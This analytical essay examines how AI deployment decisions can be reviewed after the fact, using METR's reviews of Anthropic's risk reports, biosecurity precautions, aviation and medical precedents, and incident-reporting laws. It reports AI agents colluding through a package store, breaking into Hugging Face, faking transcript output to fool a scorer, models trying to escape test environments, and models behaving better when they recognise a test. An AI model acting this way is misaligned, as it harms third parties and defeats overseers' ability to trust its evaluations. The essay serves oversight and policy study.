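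On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. After Anthropic proposed changes to the report, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

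Anthropic's judgment gets a perfect score if it is scored by outcome, but it was a weak basis for a sign-off because the evidence that later supported it did not exist when the company made the judgment.

METR raised another objection that turned out to matter. It said Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and so had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before that.

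### Had the July models crossed the line?

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to the recent break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covered newer and more capable models, so Anthropic was not admitting that the February rating was wrong.

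METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the report to work from. Mowshowitz, apparently referring to this review, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its argument but not incidents that the developer missed.

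It was harder to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had changed its threshold since February, so it judged automated research against a different threshold each time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the new threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August it said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

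After examining the claim for 11 weeks, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

Both parts of this verdict can be true, because a developer should reach an early-warning threshold before the danger becomes serious. If METR is right, Anthropic misjudged when its stronger precautions were due.

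METR's measurements come from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its capability index about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speedup was not caused by faster growth in training compute. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people, the possibility Anthropic had overlooked in February.

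These numbers don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line by July, for several reasons.

The interval extends from well below a doubling to well above it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2.

The answer also depends on whether only the speed-up from AI counts. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. By that estimate, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old rate, which is below the threshold.

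The measurements also include models that did not exist when Anthropic made its claim. Anthropic finished training two of the three newest models in the months after 15 July, according to The Indian Express. A reviewer who judged the August claim by the October figures would be using hindsight. The fair test is to recalculate the trend using only the models Anthropic had by mid-July. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the line "has already been crossed", but she was writing in November about the situation at that time.

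Staff surveys were as hard to interpret as METR had warned in May. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while the measured pace of progress had only about doubled. Both can be true, since faster work on one task may leave other tasks as the bottleneck, but nobody could have worked out the pace of progress from the survey figure.

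Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's whole interval lies above that range, so his forecast was probably too low. A judgment like "not reached, but less confident" can't be checked this way, because it could mean a 10% or a 45% chance of having crossed the threshold.

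Anthropic did not dispute METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on 5 November that many of them matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he also defends redacting much of METR's evidence. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety framework. The August claim can be scored only if Anthropic names the measurement that would settle it and the date, if any, on which it thinks its models crossed the threshold.

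### Was Anthropic too cautious in May 2025?

A developer can also be wrong by restricting a model that was never dangerous. A reviewer should judge that decision, too, on the evidence available at the time.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models. They included measures against theft of the model and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals on almost any subject (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it activated the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

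OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the company treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its "High" threshold for biology although it had no "definitive evidence" of this. The agent answered four of ten questions on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but did about as well as o3 on some other tests.

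In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial that seems to count against both companies. They gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

With groups of about equal size, these percentages correspond to about four people and five. If AI made no difference, each of the nine who finished was equally likely to come from either group, and a split of four to five would occur about 25% of the time. If AI doubled a novice's chances, about two-thirds of those who finished should have had AI, and the same split would occur about 10% of the time. The result is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled a novice's chances. A reviewer who had thought there was a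 20% chance of a doubling would now put it at about 9%.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. With about 76 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with the same reliability would have required about 320 people in each group.

It also tested only novices, and more than nine in ten of them failed with or without AI. OpenAI's experts had been most concerned about how much its agent could help people with laboratory experience. An AI model might help such people considerably even if it does little for a beginner who can't keep cells alive.

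Even a much larger trial with the same result would not show that Anthropic was wrong to act in May 2025. The company did not have that result then, and could have obtained it only by delaying the release for months or by releasing the model unprotected in the meantime. Saying that a risk can't be ruled out is a claim about the available evidence, and it can be correct even if the model turns out to be harmless.

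The precaution was justified if the harm it could be expected to prevent exceeded its cost:

p × s × H > C

Safeguards are worthwhile when p × s × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous without them, s is the share of the harm they would prevent, H is the size of that harm and C is their cost. Suppose H is 1,000 units, and the safeguards would prevent half of it and cost 10 units. They are worthwhile when p is above 2%. A developer that followed this rule perfectly in cases where p was just over 2% would restrict about 49 harmless models for each dangerous one, so a reviewer can't count each of those 49 restrictions as a mistake.

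In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that the company's biology filters block many legitimate requests and that biologists joke about how restrictive they are. He defends the filters by citing worrying results from trials of how much AI helps people with biology, and possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic has blocked. He wrote this in the autumn of 2026, so much of his evidence may concern later models, and the blocked attempts might have failed anyway.

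Results like those of Hong and colleagues should affect how strict a developer's precautions are and how long they stay in place. In the invented example, the safeguards are still worthwhile if p falls from 20% to 9%, but not if it falls to 1%. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, so it gives little reason to relax the safeguards on the much more capable models of late 2026.

Critics can also fault the release of Opus 4 for too little caution. In 2023 Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, and specify the tests that would warn of it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published those tests when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A reviewer should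 therefore record which version of the rules applied at the time of release, and judge separately whether the developer had good reason to change them.

Safeguards can also fail after a developer activates them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, that no one at the company had noticed for eleven months. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its earlier risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons upward, though to no higher than "low". Anthropic could have tested that part of its February judgment at the time by sending the filters requests they were supposed to block.

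## Who should review a sign-off, and what must they be able to see?

A developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own sign-offs and has the most to lose from a harsh verdict. It can review a decision itself or invite outsiders to review it, or the law can give a public body the power to demand the evidence. AI developers have mostly reviewed their own decisions, though a few have begun to involve outsiders.

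### Reviewing without blame

Software companies usually examine their failures in a blameless post-mortem, a written account that explains what went wrong and what to change without naming a culprit. John Allspaw described the version used at his company, the online marketplace Etsy, in 2012. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure explain in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed, and the company promises not to punish them for it. Engineers who fear dismissal will leave out the details that explain the failure, so it will probably happen again.

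Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. That is a sensible rule for repairing a service, but a reviewer of a sign-off can't assume that the deciders acted reasonably on what they knew, because that is the question under review. A blameless review of the GPT-4o update could have found that OpenAI lacked a sycophancy test and recommended one, but it could not have faulted a manager for ignoring a warning that a careful manager would have acted on.

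The method also suits an engineer who mistyped a command better than an executive who chose a launch date, because the engineer gained nothing from the outage, while a company can gain a lot from an early release. If nobody can be blamed for releasing too early, companies lose one of their few reasons to wait.

Some airlines and hospitals use a compromise called "just culture", in which managers tolerate honest mistakes but punish recklessness. Someone has to decide whether a mistake was honest or reckless, and that person should not report to whoever approved the release. A developer could first hold a blameless post-mortem to establish the facts, then have a separate panel judge the decision. If the panel worked only from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, staff could speak freely in the post-mortem because the panel could not use their words against them.

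When a developer runs its own review, it also decides what the public sees. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August 2026 risk report and published the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model's review described the text as candid and largely faithful, but criticized Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a less detailed version. The review also disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Anyone who later reviews that rating will want to read the losing side's arguments, which are the best evidence of what the company could have concluded at the time.

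### METR's questions

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth. The Decoder describes two groups of questions the researchers should answer.

The first group concerns what happened. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances.

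The second group of questions is about the cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

METR wants outsiders investigating these questions to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the test environments, and interview staff. They would also search the training data with an AI classifier, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred in training. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

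Nearly all of these questions are about the models. Investigators could answer them all, and so explain why the agents attacked a company, without finding out whether the people who let the agents run had good reason to think it was safe.

### Six days at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later.

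They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

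OpenAI asked for the last one. The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

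OpenAI first reported that its agents carried out the attack to steal test solutions. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

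The findings improved as the investigators got more access. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates) from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Any outside reviewer who depends on the developer for evidence can use this kind of check if there are two separate records of the same events.

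The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not do replays with it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The transcripts were also too long to read, many running to millions of tokens (word fragments), so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to check, replied that the summary might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't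 confident that they would have noticed.

### The approval that nobody examined

Critics objected that three people with a few days and a fixed list of questions could not properly investigate an incident of this size. METR's July proposal supports part of this objection. The agreement did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July.

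In OpenAI's defence, it twice invited the investigators back when they said their data was incomplete, and it handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A wider investigation would also have taken longer than the four weeks between the agreement and the report. Speed is a reason to publish a narrow report first, but it doesn't explain why a broader one shouldn't follow.

The narrow scope matters most for OpenAI's sign-off on the July restart. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June. On 4 July they overloaded it and it broke down, which prompted a security investigation the next day. OpenAI told the investigators that it paused some evaluations, dealt with the flaw behind the administrator access, and replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July. On 7 July it approved the restart and began launching tens of thousands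 of agents. By 17:00 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the first runs in the investigators' data, agents were again leaving each other messages in the store.

The repair had closed one route to administrator access, but an agent could post a message with only the ordinary permission to install packages. OpenAI could have restarted with fewer agents and watched the store for a day. Whether it should have thought of this depends on what the people who approved the restart knew, including what they knew about the message board staff had seen in late May. The seven questions did not cover the restart decision, and the agreement expressly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

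To judge the restart, a reviewer would need records that are not in the agents' transcripts:

- the approval itself, with the names of those who gave it and any conditions they set;
- the findings of the security investigation as they stood on 7 July;
- every earlier staff report of message boards or forbidden internet access, and who received it;
- any discussion of alternatives, such as a smaller launch or a longer pause.

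These are ordinary company documents that a reviewer could read in days. They are also the ones a company facing lawsuits has the most reason to withhold.

### What Anthropic let METR see, and publish

METR's reviews in 2026 took place on very different terms:

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could remove | What METR reported about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks inside four companies, published in May | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Not stated here | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
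| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | Any non-public information | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, 20 October | Only the internal version of the risk report | Any part, and it could veto publication | No removals |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data over 11 weeks and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

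The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The October review contained no redactions, but METR also saw the least for that review. Readers can therefore tell little about openness from a statement that nothing was redacted unless they also know how much access the reviewers had.

For the November report, METR had data on Anthropic's training methods, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic refused some of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive. After Anthropic redacted parts of the roughly 100 pages METR submitted, METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", as ETV Bharat reports. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders who read only the public report could not have discovered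 this.

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. The second concern is serious, but it only justifies keeping the details from the public. Anthropic could let another independent group read the full report in confidence and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

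METR did keep the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Otherwise, readers might have assumed the remaining evidence was complete.

The terms have since improved, at least on paper. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that METR may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information, including customer data, some details of model design and privileged information, which usually means confidential communications with lawyers. The exception for privileged information could cover a lot if Anthropic routed its incident reviews through its lawyers. Both of METR's later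 reviews began under older terms, so they don't show how the new terms work.

CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* mentions METR's investigation of the four Claude break-ins. That investigation would be a better test, but no findings about the access METR received appear to be public. METR's list of updates shows no report on the break-ins as of its latest entry, from 5 November. The list also omits the August report on Hugging Face, so a report could exist without being listed.

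Outsiders can also use access to test safeguards. According to the same list, in October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A test like this can show that a safeguard is weaker than the developer believed when relying on it.

All of these arrangements depend on a company's invitation, and even an honest reviewer has a reason to be lenient if they might not be invited back. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and negotiation over redactions.

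### How air accident investigators get the evidence

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an air accident happens must open an investigation without waiting to be asked. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative. These representatives bring advisers, often including the manufacturer's engineers.

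In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads air accident investigations. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions as well as the manufacturer's. It can subpoena evidence. It usually makes the airline and the manufacturer parties to the investigation because it needs their technical knowledge. They help establish the facts and may propose findings, but the board writes the analysis. They may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives.

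Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. American law supports this by barring the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, using the investigators' factual reports and evidence they gather themselves, but they can't show a jury the board's conclusion about the cause. This protects candour, because a company engineer can help the board find the cause without its conclusion being used against the company in those lawsuits.

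Such investigators can also examine a past sign-off. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, automatic flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In September 2019 the NTSB published its findings on how Boeing had assessed that software before the aircraft entered service. Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault, but had not tested their response to all the alarms the same sensor failure would set off. The board could criticise this assumption, on which the approval had rested, without deciding who was to blame.

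In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. A congressional committee made the estimate public in December 2019. A reviewer who saw only the wreckage and the flight recorders would not have learned of it.

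AI has no comparable body. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full November report. A subpoena could get past the redactions, and Congress could also demand the approval records that METR never saw at OpenAI. But members of Congress have political interests and few technical staff, and they tend to investigate cases that are already in the news. A permanent body could also examine near misses, as air investigators do. It would still have to learn that an incident had occurred, and unlike a plane crash, a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months.

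### What the law requires

Recent laws deal with that problem by making developers report serious incidents, but they do much less to make anyone re-examine the original decision to deploy.

| Rule | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Second look at the sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models, with fines possible from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Not expressly |
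| EU code of practice, which companies may choose to sign | Published July 2025 | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not expressly |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Not expressly |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a retrospective review. A company that signs the code must analyse the root cause of a serious incident, including any safeguards that failed. If an incident or near miss seriously undermines the company's case that a model's risk is acceptable, it must reassess that risk. At least once a year, it must also check whether it has followed its own safety framework and explain any lapses. But the reassessment concerns whether the model is acceptable now, so a company could fix the fault and comply without asking whether it should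 have released the model.

The European Commission's AI Office also has some investigative powers. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Air accident law separates investigation from punishment, but the Commission also imposes the fines, so a developer that answers candidly may help build a case against itself.

California's law leaves out many of the incidents described so far. It covers, for example, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may fit this category because OpenAI's agents faked some of the output recorded in their transcripts, though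 OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company. Quietly reading files on someone else's server might not be covered.

The California law offers an indirect way to examine a sign-off. If a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A court would then have to compare what the developer did before release with what it had promised. A developer that promised little could meet that standard and still have made a careless decision.

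Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. In September 2026, after its agents' use of public wikis became known, OpenAI announced that it would adopt rules for disclosing cases of misalignment. How much any deadline helps depends on when it begins. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit that began when OpenAI recorded the breach would have roughly halved the wait before it notified the Australian agency, but OpenAI would not have found the breach any sooner. To speed up detection, a rule would have to set a deadline for developers to search their logs.

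### Should a candid review be usable in court?

OpenAI's admission that releasing the GPT-4o update was "the wrong call" helps people learn from the case, but it also helps the lawyers suing the company. American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it. They don't allow later safety improvements as proof of negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them, but this rule often doesn't cover a report explaining why the improvements were needed.

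Hiring outside experts through a law firm doesn't reliably keep a review secret. After hackers stole data on about 100 million of its customers in 2019, the American bank Capital One had the security firm Mandiant investigate under the direction of its lawyers. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A company that wants to avoid such disclosure will ask for less in writing, which leaves the next reviewer and the company's own engineers with less to work with.

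The benefits of publication go mostly to others, so developers left to themselves will publish too little. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that exposed Anthropic's break-ins, and probably led to the discovery of Google's. OpenAI bore the embarrassment and legal risk, while much of the benefit went to its competitors and the organisations they had broken into.

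A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send analyses of medical errors to certified patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't obtain those analyses. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical records, so a hospital can't use the law to hide what happened.

A similar rule for AI would keep post-mortem interviews and reviewers' conclusions out of damages suits. Courts would still have access to transcripts, test results, staff warnings and approval records. Families suing a developer would therefore keep the evidence of what the company knew, but they would lose a ready-made expert opinion and might have to pay for their own, which is a serious burden when the developer holds most of the expertise.

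Such protection is hard to justify while the developer still chooses the reviewer, the questions and the redactions, because the developer would get immunity for an account that nobody could check. Airlines and aircraft makers accept different terms, under which investigators can take evidence without the company's consent and publish what they find.

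## What can a developer do when the verdict will come too late?

A developer that waits a year for evidence about a model will have replaced it several times by then. The developer has to decide on earlier, weaker evidence and arrange the release to limit the damage from a mistake.

### When does an old model's record count?

Evidence about an old model is relevant to a new one if the two share whatever produced the result. If both learned from users' thumbs-up ratings, a finding that these ratings encourage flattery applies to both. If the developer approved both with the same tests, a fault that the tests missed in the old model could also be present in the new one. And if the same people use both, the developer still knows facts about them, such as how many ask for personal advice, even if the training has changed.

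In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, the company calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A developer can put a number on that discount. Suppose it has watched 1,000 runs of a new agent and 20,000 runs of the old one, all without a serious incident. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents:

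upper limit ≈ 3 / (new runs + a × old runs)

Here a is the weight of an old run, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (treat it as a run of the new model). The limit is 0.3% if a is 0, 0.1% if a is 0.1, and about 0.014% if a is 1. Because the choice of a can change the limit twentyfold, the developer should fix a before it sees the new results. It can base the choice on how well results from its earlier models predicted those of their successors.

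A review that arrives after the model has gone is most useful when it explains why the developer missed the fault, because lessons about the developer's checks last longer than lessons about one model. The mix of reward signals that made GPT-4o flatter people matters less once OpenAI trains its models differently, but without a sycophancy test, the same fault could have got through in any later model. A future Claude may not share the recklessness of an early Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic will still need to check that its offline exercises are really offline.

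### What makes a surrogate measure valid?

A surrogate measure is something measurable now that stands in for a harm measurable only later. Doctors use blood pressure in this way as a surrogate for strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out strict conditions for a valid surrogate in medical trials. Applied to AI, they require that changing the model affects both the surrogate and the harm, that the surrogate predicts the harm, and that it captures the model's whole effect on the harm:

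P(harm | surrogate, model) = P(harm | surrogate)

Once a reviewer knows a user's score on the surrogate, knowing which model the user had should not change the reviewer's estimate of that user's risk. This condition is the hardest to meet, as an invented example shows. In the example, the surrogate is whether a user gets a lot of flattery, and the rates are cases of harm per 10,000 users.

| | Rate among heavily flattered users | Rate among others | Share heavily flattered | Overall rate |
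|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| New model, if only flattery changed | 4 | 1 | 10% | 1.3 |
| New model, if its better memory also doubles everyone's risk | 8 | 2 | 10% | 2.6 |

Flattery falls by four-fifths in both versions of the new model, but slightly more people come to harm with the version in the last row than with the old model. Flattery predicts harm among the users of each model, yet a developer who compared these two models by flattery alone would wrongly conclude that the new one is safer.

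Drug regulators have made this mistake. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular rhythms. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared them with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs improved the surrogate, the number of extra beats, but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

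A surrogate can also exaggerate a benefit. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it had delayed tumour growth by more than five months in one trial. Later trials found a shorter delay and no evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA revoked that approval in November 2011, almost four years after granting it.

Blood pressure is a better surrogate because strokes fell along with it in trials of several unrelated kinds of drug. A developer could look for the same pattern by comparing changes in a surrogate with changes in later harm across many model updates. This takes time, because the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 with five updates, or 0.63 with ten, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The developer would also need to know how its users fared in the long run. No developer appears to have published such a validation,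 so every AI surrogate is provisional.

### Three candidates

A developer can easily get sycophancy scores before release, and some evidence suggests that sycophancy affects users over time. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which three weeks of repeated conversation with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found their dealings with other people. These outcomes are closer to lasting harm than a flattering answer is, but still far from a delusion or a suicide.

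Signs of dependence are closer to the harm, though most appear only after release and some are misleading. Li and colleagues mention studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. But regular ChatGPT users became less lonely when Zhao and colleagues had them give up AI for two weeks. Feeling better after a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to loneliness over months. Li and colleagues propose looking for patterns such as repeated unjustified agreement, increasingly narrow recommendations, and a model that keeps returning to a weakness it has inferred in the user. They say researchers still have to validate these signals, and they warn that simulated users can't show whether real people become dependent.

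The rate at which a model exceeds its instructions is a natural surrogate for break-ins, since a break-in is an extreme case of the same behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on a similar measure and found that, in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

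A model that recognises tests can make any of its pre-release scores meaningless. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026, warned that models may behave well in tests to get a good score and then behave differently in real use (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his argument). Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will overstep in 1% of all tests. If its successor behaves the same way in real use but recognises 90% of tests, that rate will fall to 0.5%, and the developer will report an improvement although nothing has changed for users.

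Training can also make a surrogate unreliable. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause, so the developer needs evidence from beyond those tests. The developer can keep some tests out of training and check their results against a sample of real use.

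### A sign-off that someone can check later

Since the evidence will be incomplete, the record of the decision should make it easy to find out later what was wrong. This invented example concerns an update to a chatbot that many people use for personal advice:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Model B to 5% of adult users on 1 March 2027 and to the rest on 1 June, unless a trigger is met. Approved by the head of safety. |
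| Evidence relied on | 600 test conversations of at least 40 turns, of which 4% were sycophantic (Model A: 7%). A four-week trial with 20,000 users. Stored copies of both. |
| Not known | Any effect of more than four weeks' use. Any effect on people who are already unwell. |
| Predictions | By 1 June, under 5% of sampled real conversations will be sycophantic (80% confident). By 1 September, signs of dependence will be no more common than among users kept on Model A (70% confident). |
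| Dissent | One tester thinks the model discourages people from seeing friends, and wanted another month. The approver read the 12 conversations she cited, agreed about two, and chose a small first stage because of them. |
| Withdrawal triggers | Return users to Model A within 24 hours if more than 6% of a weekly sample of 2,000 conversations are sycophantic, or if signs of dependence are a quarter more common than with Model A. |
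| Expiry | 1 September 2027. Without a new approval, Model B closes to new users that day and to everyone on 1 October. |

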